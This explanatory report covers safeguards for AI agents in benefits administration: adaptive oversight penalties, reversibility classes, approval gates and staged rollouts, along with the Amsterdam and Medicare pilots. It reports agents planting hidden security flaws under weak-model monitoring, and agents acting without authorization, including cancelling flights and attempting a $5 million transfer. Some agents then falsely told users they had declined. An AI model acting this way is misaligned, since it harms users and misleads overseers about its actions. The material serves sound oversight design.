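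An agent's effects can also be compared with what would have happened at the agency without it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) draws the line between benefit and detriment at the value of the world with no agent deployed. People keep working in that world, so the comparison doesn't assume that cases sit untouched. The paper measures how catastrophic an outcome is by how far it undoes the benefits of earlier human activity. An agency could estimate this baseline by leaving a random share of cases with caseworkers, but if the caseworkers' practice was harmful, the agent would be penalized for departing from it.

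### Adjusting the weight as errors appear

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to agents built on language models and replaces its fixed penalty weight with one, λ, that changes during use. The main agent proposes several actions and scores each for usefulness. Overseers, which may be weaker AI models, then score each proposal and a cautious fallback, such as deferring the decision. The penalty for a proposal is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and for the fallback. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness score minus λ times the penalty.

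No one has to calculate reachability or define a full set of states. But the method inherits AUP's penalty on good changes. If every overseer considers a reinstatement safer than deferring the case, the difference still counts as a penalty.

After each decision, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the action did harm. It then updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target).

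Here η is the step size and the target is the average loss the operator will accept. With a step size of 0.3 and a target of 5%, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore offset one harmful action, which keeps the long-run rate of harmful actions at about one in 20.

The guarantee is that after n decisions the average loss is at most

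target + ((λ* − λ₀) ÷ η + 1) ÷ n,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ* is a weight high enough to make the agent choose the fallback every time. It holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary has chosen. It assumes that the fallback never causes a loss, that the overseers can distinguish every other action from it, and that the system observes the true loss straight away.

Suppose the benefits agency starts with λ at 0 and λ* is 3. For 10,000 decisions with a 5% target, the guarantee allows up to 511 harmful ones. The target accounts for 500, and the other 11 allow for harm while the right weight is being learned. The agency could reduce the 11 to one by starting λ at 3, so that the agent defers every case at first and then gradually defers fewer. The agency should start at 3 if harmful actions can cause people to lose their homes.

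Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software repair tasks. They secretly told a coding agent to plant a security flaw in its most thorough solution about half the time. Ten weaker models reviewed each proposed change, with only a small random sample of the surrounding code for context. Without oversight, the system accepted a flawed change in 55% of tasks. With oversight, the rate was 5.0% for a target of 5%, 9.7% for a target of 10%, and 17.0% for a target of 20%.

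The safer system solved fewer tasks. The unconstrained agent solved 29.0%, the system with a 5% target solved 14.3%, and the fallback alone solved 12.0%. With the 5% target, an agency in a comparable position would get little more from its agent than from the cautious fallback.

The other main test used two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records ethical violations such as deception and theft. In one game, a 10% target cut the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9% while the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In the other, the same target cut the rate from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of the reward. A model of the same kind as the main agent identified the violations, so the figures depend partly on its judgement.

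Adjusting the weight is most useful when conditions change. Overman and Bayati compared their method with AUP at a fixed weight in a gridworld where the risk of harming wildlife rose and fell with the seasons. Both had violation rates of about 23%, but their method earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP, whose fixed weight made the agent wait too long in the safe season. Similarly, HMRC's matches were wrong more often in the rollout than in the pilot, so a weight that suited the pilot would have been too low for the rollout.

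A benefits agency would struggle to supply the feedback. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to D decisions adds D ÷ n to the limit on average loss after n decisions. If tribunals take a year to identify wrongful stops and the agent makes 10,000 decisions in that year, the limit after the first 10,000 is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. If half of the wrongful stops never come to light because the claimants don't appeal, the system will also count those stops as harmless, and the true rate of wrongful stops could settle at about twice the target. The agency could get faster and more representative feedback by having caseworkers check a random sample of the agent's decisions within days.

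Even with perfect feedback, the method controls only the average rate of harm, and it learns from harm after someone has suffered it. The paper describes the method as less suitable for very rare catastrophes and recommends monitoring individual actions as well. An agency would still need developers' written rules and approval gates to stop its agent from deleting a file or sharing a fraud label the first time it tried.

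## Making language-model agents check first and undo afterwards

The AI agents that public agencies buy today usually run on a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The company has already trained the model, so an agency can't add a side-effect penalty to the reward used in training. But the agency can choose the agent's instructions and tools, and it can require checks before the agent's request changes a claimant's case.

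### Written rules for agents

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, said that models should minimize side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and favour approaches that are easy to reverse. Before an irreversible step, a model was to limit the damage if its plan failed, for instance by saving a backup, doing a trial run or writing down how to reverse the step. In one example, a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails, and the recommended reply is to offer to archive them instead, so that the user can get them back.

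These are considerations for a model to weigh, not prohibitions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says a model should balance them against completing the task quickly and effectively. The company also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the update also weakened the side-effects section from a root-level rule, which users and developers can't override, to a user-level principle, which they can override with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although according to the AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. An agency should check whether its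 supplier's instructions to the agent override the principle.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. Both documents describe what a developer is aiming for, so an auditor can't rely on either alone, and the agency has to test what the agent does.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, written for departments that use agents, lists recoverability as one of its two principles specific to agents. Staff should be able to pause or stop an agent and quickly return it to a safe state, and the department should log every action in a system that the agent can't change. If a full undo isn't possible, staff need previews, human approval and a way to correct the result. Lawyers should identify uses for which an agent would be inappropriate because nobody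 could reverse its actions.

The guide also states that a design should include a human review or confirmation step when an agent's action changes the state of a system, for example by sending, spending or updating a record. The exception is an action that is trivially reversible and has a "demonstrably low" expected impact. An action has to meet both conditions, so correcting a claimant's address would normally need confirmation. A caseworker can restore the old address in seconds, but if the new one is wrong, a stranger may read about the claimant's income in the next letter.

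### How often agents act without checking

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differed by one detail. The agent should do one task but refuse or ask a question in the other, for example because an instruction was ambiguous or two records disagreed. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right.

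The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and properly held back on 59.1% of the others. In 19.7% of the runs where they should have held back, they neither held back nor objected.

In another 2.6% of those runs, the agents acted and then told the user that they had declined. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

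The models were no more careful when a mistake would change something. When they should have held back, they effectively refused about as often in tasks that involved a change (63.0%) as in tasks that only asked for information (62.0%). An agency therefore can't assume that a model will take extra care before an irreversible step.

Newer models do much better on at least one kind of check. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations match that name. The researchers wrote 16 requests of this kind, varied what the agent's search showed, and counted how often the agent took the irreversible action without asking. They tested 36 earlier agents, then ran Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra on selected versions in October 2026.

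| What the search showed | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| One record, the only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two matches, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When the search gave a count of two, the newest models always opened the second record and never went on to act. Most of the earlier agents could report the count if asked separately, but many of them acted anyway. Adding an instruction to do only what the user's words authorized cut the rate at which they acted from 54% to 9%. It also made most of them much less likely to act when there was only one record and no reason to hesitate.

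The agency has to fix its search tool to solve the problem in the table's second row, because better models can't solve it. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's searches return the same results whether one record matches or two, the agent will act without asking equally often in both cases. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the search also checked the customer's street, task completion stayed close to what it was with only one such customer. A benefits agency could require a claim number and date of birth before its agent can open a file for editing.

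An undo function can also make agents less careful. Zhao and colleagues propose a standard under which an agent may act on an unsettled point if it tells the user while the action can still be undone. When they gave 13 earlier agents a tool for undoing their changes, agents that had previously held back acted more often. But 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the second record in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The case system should therefore notify the user automatically whenever an agent makes a reversible change.

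### Building actions that someone can undo

**Saving the prior state.** The simplest safeguard is to save a copy of a record before the agent changes it. That may not be enough to put things back exactly as they were. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- The full prior state is on record, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
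- Whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log that shows an old bank account number may meet the first condition. But if only the payments team can change account numbers, the agent can't reverse its own mistake. Once money has gone to the new account, the third condition fails too.

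Restoring a saved copy can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then undid the agent's edit in different ways. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later edit every time. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit when the later edit was in a different paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to resolve. In Git, which programmers use to track file versions, the undo command removed a colleague's later commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

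The remedy is to reverse only what the agent changed, and only if nobody has changed it since. In a database test, the researchers' software restored a row's old value only if the row still held the value the agent had written. The software undid the agent's change when someone had since edited a different row, and left the row alone when someone had edited the same one.

**Drafts and delayed sending.** An agency cannot recall a letter once a landlord has received it, so it needs to catch mistakes before sending. The Government of Canada recommends giving agents read-only or drafting access by default and adding permission to send or update only for the step that needs it. An agency can also hold approved letters until the next working day, so that staff can cancel one as easily as they can restore a database field.

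A permitted action can still trigger a forbidden one. In an example from the Canadian guide, an agent is only allowed to draft replies to the public, but the ticketing software marks some cases as closed when a draft is ready. The guide suggests an automatic pause if the agent triggers a closure, and a tested procedure for reopening the cases.

**Compensating actions.** One benefits task may involve a case system, a payments system, a print room and a debt collector, and no single undo command covers them all. Software engineers handle such tasks with the "saga" pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. The engineers split a long task into steps and prepare a compensating action for each, such as a refund for a payment. If the fourth step fails, the software compensates for the third, second and first, in that order. SagaLLM, a 2025 system by Chang and Geng,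 applies the idea to plans that several language-model agents carry out together.

Compensating for an action does not always undo all its effects. When Waghmare and Sufi created a database table and then deleted it, an empty internal table sometimes remained. That leftover table is trivial, but a claimant who gets a refund a month late may still have paid an overdraft fee. Engineers should put steps that nobody can compensate for as late as possible, so that an earlier failure stops the task before it reaches them.

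**Keys for repeated requests.** Suppose the agent asks the payments system to pay 500 in arrears and gets no reply. The request may have failed, or the payment may have gone through and the reply been lost. If the agent retries, it might pay twice. To prevent this, the agent attaches a key to the request, and the payments system stores the key with the result. When a second request arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored result without paying again.

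The key should come from the case and the step, for example the claim number, the decision number and the word "arrears". If the agent generated a random key each time, it could lose the old key in a crash, restart from an earlier point and pay again under a new one. Waghmare and Sufi mention a related tool, ACRFence, which records irreversible effects so that an agent restored to an earlier point doesn't simply repeat them.

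An **approval gate** is software that holds an agent's request until an official approves it. It should run outside the agent, and only the gate should have the password for the tool the agent wants to use. An agent that has misread its instructions, or followed malicious ones hidden in a claimant's email, then can't send anything by itself. The approval should cover the exact content, so an agent that later changes the amount in a letter needs a new approval. Developers are starting to add similar checks to consumer products. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that go through a separate check before they act.

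### Grading tools from R0 to R4

To decide which actions need a gate, Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions for exact restoration hold | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
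| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act without explicit authorization |

The class can depend on the details of a request, since the same database tool may read a record or delete it. The software puts any tool it doesn't recognize into R4 unless a trusted label shows otherwise. Canada's impact questionnaire lacks this cautious treatment of missing information.

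Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help grade 536 tools from 20 software servers. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, rated 148 and agreed with the original grade for only 75. He rated 67 of the others higher and six lower. The sample included all 31 tools originally in R1, but Sufi placed only two tools in that class.

This was a weak test of the grades because Sufi is a coauthor and, for 139 of the tools, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. The paper does not treat the result as a measure of accuracy. But an agency should be wary of letting an agent act alone just because one person has labelled a tool "restorable". The reviewer and the registry differed partly over whether an outsider might see the change and who could carry out the recovery, and the answers to those questions vary between agencies.

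The labels that software makers attach to their own tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", are no substitute for Waghmare and Sufi's grades. The labels and grades disagreed for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared, and for 61 of those the disagreement affected whether an agent would have to ask for approval. The labels also have no category for actions that someone can compensate for, which would include most payments.

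One of the scheme's conventions is risky in benefits administration. If a change triggers a notification as a by-product, the scheme grades the change by how well someone can restore the record. A tool that suspends a payment and automatically writes to the landlord could therefore get a mild grade. The agency should instead grade that tool by how reversible the letter is. Waghmare and Sufi themselves warn that reversibility doesn't replace an assessment of severity.

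Waghmare and Sufi compare their scheme with POLAR, a 2026 system by Kang and colleagues. POLAR uses a structured description of a domain to search for a sequence of actions that would reverse a proposed action, and rejects the proposal if its reversibility falls below a threshold. This could help with tools or combinations of tools that nobody has graded. Waghmare and Sufi didn't test the two systems against each other, but they suggest an agency could combine them.

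### A change of address that creates a debt

Suppose a claimant who receives 500 a month tells the benefits agency that she moved five months ago. The rate in her new area is 440, so the agency has overpaid her by 300. Its language-model agent has to correct her address, recalculate the award, send her a letter and start recovering the debt.

| Step | Likely class | Before the step takes effect | If the step was wrong |
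|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the address | R1 until the agency uses the new address | Match the claim number and date of birth; save the old address; get a caseworker's confirmation | Restore the address, if nobody has changed it since |
| Recalculate the award | R2 once it changes a payment | Prepare a draft; attach a key so that the change applies only once | Recalculate and pay the arrears |
| Send the letter | R4 | Get approval for the exact text; hold it until the next working day | Send a correction |
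| Start recovery of the debt | R3 | Get separate approval; wait until the time to object has passed | Cancel the debt, refund any money collected and recall the case from any collector |

The order of the steps matters if the agent crashes halfway. If it crashes after sending the letter, the claimant knows about a debt that the agency hasn't begun to collect, and a caseworker can finish the task. If it starts recovery first and crashes before sending the letter, a collector might contact her about a debt she has never heard of.

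Undoing the steps in strict reverse order would cause a different problem. Suppose the agent opened the wrong file, and the claimant who now owes 300 has never moved. The software would cancel the debt, send a correction letter, restore the award and only then restore the address, so the letter would go to the wrong house. The engineer has to make an exception so that the software restores the address before it sends anything. Even then, the first letter has already disclosed the claimant's details to whoever lives at the other address, and the agency should tell her.

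Restoring the saved award could also be a mistake. Suppose that after the agent cut the award from 500 to 440, a caseworker added a disability supplement of 50, making it 490. Restoring the saved figure would give the claimant 500 and erase the supplement. Reversing only the agent's deduction of 60 would give her the correct 550.

Before launch, the engineer can run the task on test cases, stop the agent after each step, and check every system involved. The engineer should start a second run with a repeated request and a third with a later edit by a caseworker. The Government of Canada suggests recording how long it takes to pause an agent, how long it takes to fix a mistake, and how many cases the mistake affected.

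### Approving by habit

The obvious objection to approval gates is that people stop reading what they approve. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec warned that asking users to confirm trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". The Canadian guide tells departments to plan for reviewer fatigue and to work out in advance how much oversight they will need and who will do it.

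Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often their gate would interrupt by applying their rules to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have requested approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request. A crude rule that required approval for every change would have produced almost as many requests, 1,895.

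At that rate, 10,000 cases would produce about 15,700 requests. An official who spent two minutes on each would need around 525 hours, or 14 working weeks. A manager under pressure would be tempted to cut the time per request to ten seconds.

Requiring approval only for the most serious actions reduces the number of approvals but misses more attacks. The recordings also included runs in which someone had planted malicious instructions for the agent. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of the successful attacks. Their gate would have stopped all 29, the rule requiring approval for every change would have stopped 18, and a rule limited to high-severity actions would have stopped nine. The high-severity rule would have required only 1,087 approvals over the harmless runs. The gate's advantage over the rule for every change came entirely from treating web page visits as possible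 information leaks, so it may not carry over to an agent that never uses the web.

An agency can also reduce the number of requests by grouping them. In the change-of-address task, one screen could show the claimant's message, both addresses, the old and new awards, and the letter. The caseworker would approve the first three steps together and the debt recovery separately, making two decisions instead of four. A single screen also makes mistakes easier to spot, because someone who sees only a request to change an award from 500 to 440 cannot tell that the agent opened the wrong file.

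For low-impact actions that are easy to reverse, such as adding a note to a file, the agency can drop approval and have someone check a random sample. Keeping more version histories would add actions to this group. In Waghmare and Sufi's recordings, however, saving files beforehand removed only one of the 1,904 requests, because few of the recorded actions could be fully reversed from a saved copy.

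The agency should also measure whether its reviewers notice errors. It can add test cases with deliberate mistakes to the approval queue and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 26 out of 40, review probably stops about 65% of similar mistakes. If an agent got 200 out of 10,000 letters wrong, about 70 of the incorrect letters would still be sent.

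## Introducing the system in stages

No test or review catches every error, so an agency also has to limit how many people a new system can affect before anyone knows how often it is wrong. In a staged rollout, the agency gives the system a small share of the cases, checks the results, and only then gives it more. The agency also needs a stop rule, a condition set in advance for halting or withdrawing the system.

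### The steps of a rollout

The agency first runs the system on real cases, but nobody acts on its output and caseworkers can't see it. An independent team later compares the system's answers with the caseworkers' decisions. Caseworkers make mistakes too, so where the two disagree, a senior colleague should decide the case without knowing which answer came from the system. The team should also check some cases where the two agree, because both may be wrong.

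A silent run harms nobody, but it can't show how claimants will react. The agency therefore tries the system on a small number of real cases. It should draw these at random, because if a manager picks simple cases, the results will make the system look better than it is.

The agency then expands in steps, changing only the number of cases each time. HMRC, by contrast, changed its checks, form and travel data between its child benefit pilot and the rollout, so the pilot's error rate was measured on a different process from the one HMRC introduced. The agency should move a system back at least one step after any new data source, letter or software version, or after a supplier replaces the language model behind an agent.

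The agency has to be able to return to the old process at any point in the rollout. It could leave one case in ten, chosen at random, with caseworkers, which would keep them in practice and provide a comparison with the system's results. It could also switch the system off for a day every few months to test whether the office can manage without it.

| Step | What to measure | Who measures it | What stops the rollout |
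|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | How many flags are right, overall and for each group of claimants | Caseworkers who can't see the flags, with auditors counting the results | Too few correct flags, or a fault that affects a whole group |
| First 200 flags | The same, plus replies, time to restore payments, and rent arrears | A team independent of the supplier and the project manager, which checks every case | The same, or a wrongly stopped payment that staff can't restore on time |
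| Next 2,000 | The same for a random sample of 400, plus the length of the queue | The same team | The same, or a queue that staff can't clear before the stage ends |
| Last 7,800 | The same for a random sample each month | Internal auditors | The same, for as long as the system runs |
| Return to the old process | How long caseworkers need to take back the full caseload | Auditors watching a practice run | A failed practice run, which blocks the next increase |

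The official who can stop the rollout should not be the one whose career depends on finishing it.

### The first 200 flags

The benefits agency wants to know whether its flags are accurate enough for it to stop payments without first checking each case. By its own figures, at least 84.3% of the flags must be right. In a first stage of 200 flags, up to 31 can be wrong, and the agency stops the rollout if it finds a 32nd.

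Suppose the independent team checks all 200, at a cost of 10,000, and finds that 60 are wrong. The 95% interval for the error rate is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200) = 0.30 ± 0.064,

or about 24% to 36%. The highest error rate the rule allows is 15.7%, so an unlucky draw is a very unlikely explanation.

The rollout stops after at most 60 wrongful decisions instead of 3,000. If each one causes lasting harm worth 3,000, the total damage is 180,000 instead of 9 million, and about six eligible people can't pay their rent instead of 300. If the agency gets the results of the checks before it stops payments, nobody wrongly loses money. The agency may not even need all 200 checks, since at this error rate it would find the 32nd wrong flag after about 107 checks.

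If the agency stops the rollout, it still handles the other 9,800 flags by continuing to write to people and check their cases before acting on them. This was already the better course if only 70% of flags are right.

A closer result would be harder to interpret. With 31 wrong flags the system passes, but the interval runs from about 11% to 21%. A system that is right only 82% of the time would pass roughly one time in five. The agency could instead expand only if 21 or fewer flags are wrong, stop if 42 or more are wrong, and otherwise check another 200. The whole interval is below 15.7% at 21 wrong flags and above it at 42. The drawback is that a system with 90% accuracy would qualify for expansion on the first batch only about two times in three. The agency should also add the batches together and limit their number, because a bad system will eventually pass if the agency keeps drawing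 new batches until one does.

An overall error rate can hide a serious fault in how the system treats one group. Suppose 20 of the 200 flags concern people who work across a border, and 15 of those are wrong, along with ten of the other 180. That makes 25 wrong flags, or 12.5%, which passes the basic rule even though three-quarters of the flags on cross-border workers are wrong. The stop rule therefore needs a second condition for groups. An estimate from 20 cases is rough, but 15 errors are enough to justify stopping that group's cases and looking for the cause.

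### How long a stage should last

If the agency relied on complaints instead of independent checks, it might expand before the errors appeared. Suppose a quarter of the 60 wrongly flagged people complain within two weeks. The agency would count 15 errors in 200 cases, or 7.5%, and move on to the next 2,000 flags. At the true error rate of 30%, that stage would produce another 600 wrongful decisions. Appeals have the same weakness because they arrive late and many people never file one.

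Checkers can identify a wrong flag within days, but an eviction may come months after a missed payment. Each stage should last at least as long as the slowest effect in its stop rule takes to appear. If arrears take three months to show up in the agency's follow-up calls, a two-week stage is too short to show whether the system causes them.

The halt should also take effect automatically. HMRC kept opening enquiries for about two weeks after it realised something was wrong. Software that blocks new cases once the limit is reached would not have had to wait for officials to decide.

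Introducing the system slowly has a cost if it turns out to be good. When 90% of flags are right, stopping a payment at once is worth 5,100 per flag and checking first is worth 4,900, so checking first on the other 9,800 flags would forgo about 2 million. But if only 50% are right, stopping at once is worth 1,500 and checking first is worth 2,700, so stopping all those payments at once would yield nearly 12 million less than checking first.

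### Learning by waiting and learning by trying

Economists disagree about how quickly society should adopt a technology that may be dangerous. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) favours adopting it slowly at first and speeding up as the evidence becomes more reassuring. In their model, a new technology makes each sector of the economy more productive but may also cause serious damage, and some sectors that adopt it can't go back to the old technology. Society learns about the danger over time, whether or not it uses the technology widely. If the damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. Private firms adopt too quickly in the model when they don't pay for all the damage.

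Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) assumes instead that regulators discover harms only when people use AI. Under this assumption, they learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption lets them find and respond to problems sooner. The argument for faster adoption is stronger when society can reverse it.

An older literature in environmental economics treats both kinds of learning together. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, consider a planner who decides how much of a natural area to develop now and how much later. Information may arrive by itself, or the planner may get it by developing, as when drilling shows whether there is oil. They define two quantities, in which V is the expected value of the best plan:

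- waiting value = V(information may arrive by itself) − V(no information)
- testing value = V(information may arrive by itself or through use) − V(information may arrive by itself)

As in Arrow and Fisher's model, development is permanent. The planner cares only about average results, preserving the area costs something now, and the chance of learning rises with the amount developed.

In an earlier model by A. Myrick Freeman, any development reveals everything, so a planner should develop either the whole area or a tiny part of it. Attanasi and Montesano instead assume that learning increases with the amount developed, which often makes it best to develop part of the area. The chance to test can lead a planner to preserve more now, because the planner develops part of the area as a test instead of developing all of it. They were surprised to find that the testing value rises with the chance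 that information arrives by itself.

Each model fits some of what a public agency needs to learn. The agency can measure the accuracy of its flags in a silent run, so it would learn nothing more about accuracy by stopping payments. This is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, except that the information comes from staff who check cases, and the agency could not get it just by waiting. Their assumption about damage also fits cases in which claimants lose their homes. Gans's assumption fits what the agency can learn only by using the system, such as how many claimants reply to a letter or how long a reinstatement takes.

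But a public agency can learn most of what it needs to know about the system from a few cases. With 200 flags, the margin of error is about six percentage points. Using all 10,000 would reduce it to about one, but would lead to 2,940 more wrongful decisions. Gans's argument therefore gives agencies good reason to start a small trial early, but little reason to expand it quickly. The argument also depends on regulators noticing the harm. If wrongly treated claimants stay silent and nobody follows up with them, the agency will harm them and learn little from it.

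The agency can also calculate how large a trial is worthwhile. Suppose it knows that 70% of flags are right, but doesn't know whether a wrongful stop does 1,000 or 20,000 of lasting harm, and thinks the two equally likely. It can find out only by following people whose payments have stopped.

Stopping at once is worth 3,900 in the first case and −1,800 in the second, or 1,050 on average, while checking first is worth 3,800 in both. Each flag in the trial therefore loses an average of 2,750 compared with checking first. If the trial shows that the harm is low, the agency gains 100 on each later flag, so the expected gain per later flag is 50. A trial of 200 flags would lose 550,000 and gain 490,000. A trial of 100 would lose 275,000 and gain 495,000, provided that following the 30 or so wrongly stopped claimants is enough to show whether the harm is low.

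In this calculation, those 30 people bear losses so that the agency can gain information, and some of them may not be able to pay their rent. Before running such a trial, the agency should try to learn the same thing from people it wrongly suspended in the past.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved closer investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on it in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city left gender, nationality and age out of the model's inputs, but tests on past cases showed that the model still wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. The developers corrected for this by weighting the training cases differently, and the bias largely disappeared in further tests.

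In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 live applications over three months. The model was biased again, this time towards wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. An advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the project from early on. The city ended the project later that year.

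The pilot worked as a pilot should. It tested the model on new applicants, measured errors for different groups, compared the model with caseworkers, and ended in a decision not to continue. A person investigated each flag, so a wrong one usually led to lost time and worry for the applicant rather than lost income. The caseworkers were still in place to carry on the work when the pilot ended.

Amsterdam's result also limits what an agency can conclude from a silent run on old cases. The corrected model looked fair on old cases but proved unfair on live applications. An agency therefore needs to measure fairness for each group again in the first live stage, even if earlier tests found no problems.

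### Medicare's WISeR trial

Medicare, the American public health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled, is running a much larger trial. Doctors in its traditional program have rarely needed approval before treating a patient. *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, announced a six-year trial of technology-assisted prior authorization, or approval in advance.

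The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections for back pain. In each state, a private company uses AI to help review requests for these services. CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* explains that the company may earn a payment when it refuses a request, as long as nobody overturns the refusal on resubmission or appeal.

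The trial has several features of a good staged rollout. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS chose the states partly because it could compare them with others. The trial leaves out emergency services and services where delay would pose a substantial risk. Companies should answer within 72 hours, a clinician has to review every refusal, and doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. CMS audits the companies, cuts their pay for inaccurate decisions, and may remove one with "a high rate of inaccuracy". A stop rule would also set in advance the rate of inaccuracy at which CMS removes a company.

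CMS started the trial before all the software was ready. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduced the first thousand or so pages of internal records, which became public after the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for them. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS that its software lacked some functions and that it had not fully tested the rest, but CMS kept the launch date. Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was complete. This was a sensible fallback because it left patients roughly where they had been before the trial.

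Innovaccer's *CMS WISeR Model*, a presentation it gave with the Ohio Hospital Association, lists issuing decisions in the first phase of the company's work and building the operations and outcomes reports that CMS required in the second. A staged rollout needs the reports first, because nobody can apply a stop rule without their figures.

Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, published over 800 more pages in October. They include letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies within three months of the launch. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes what CMS wrote:

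- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.
- Virtix, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and its pattern of refusals raised questions.
- Innovaccer had missed an extended deadline of 5 February for opening its online portal.

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said the faults were technical and hadn't affected its clinical reviews. As Hanson notes, the letters show that CMS was supervising the companies, but they don't establish that patients lost care they needed. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny* (2026) adds that the corrective action against Virtix concerned its operations, including missed time limits, not the accuracy of its AI.

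There is little evidence on accuracy. According to EFF, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Neither figure is an error rate, because a refusal may be correct. Georgetown University's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports, citing the Washington Post, that about 62% of requests in Texas passed at first and 84% had passed after a physician's review. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that had initially failed. If the companies' first answers had been final, many patients would have gone without treatment that a physician thought Medicare should cover.

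Waiting was a problem even for patients whose requests were approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. For *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) interviewed an Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection. A company can reverse a refusal at any time, but the patient will already have spent weeks in pain.

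A stop rule could have applied to each case as well as to the whole trial. If CMS had treated every request as approved after 72 hours, the 83-day wait would have ended on the third day. CMS would have paid for some unnecessary procedures, but the companies would have had a strong reason to answer on time because they earn nothing from approvals.

The trial appears to have changed what doctors do. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the first six months. Steroid injections fell by 7% in the six states but rose by 14% elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell by 22% in those states and by 4% elsewhere. Services that CMS had planned to include but never included showed no significant change, which suggests the approval requirement caused the drop.

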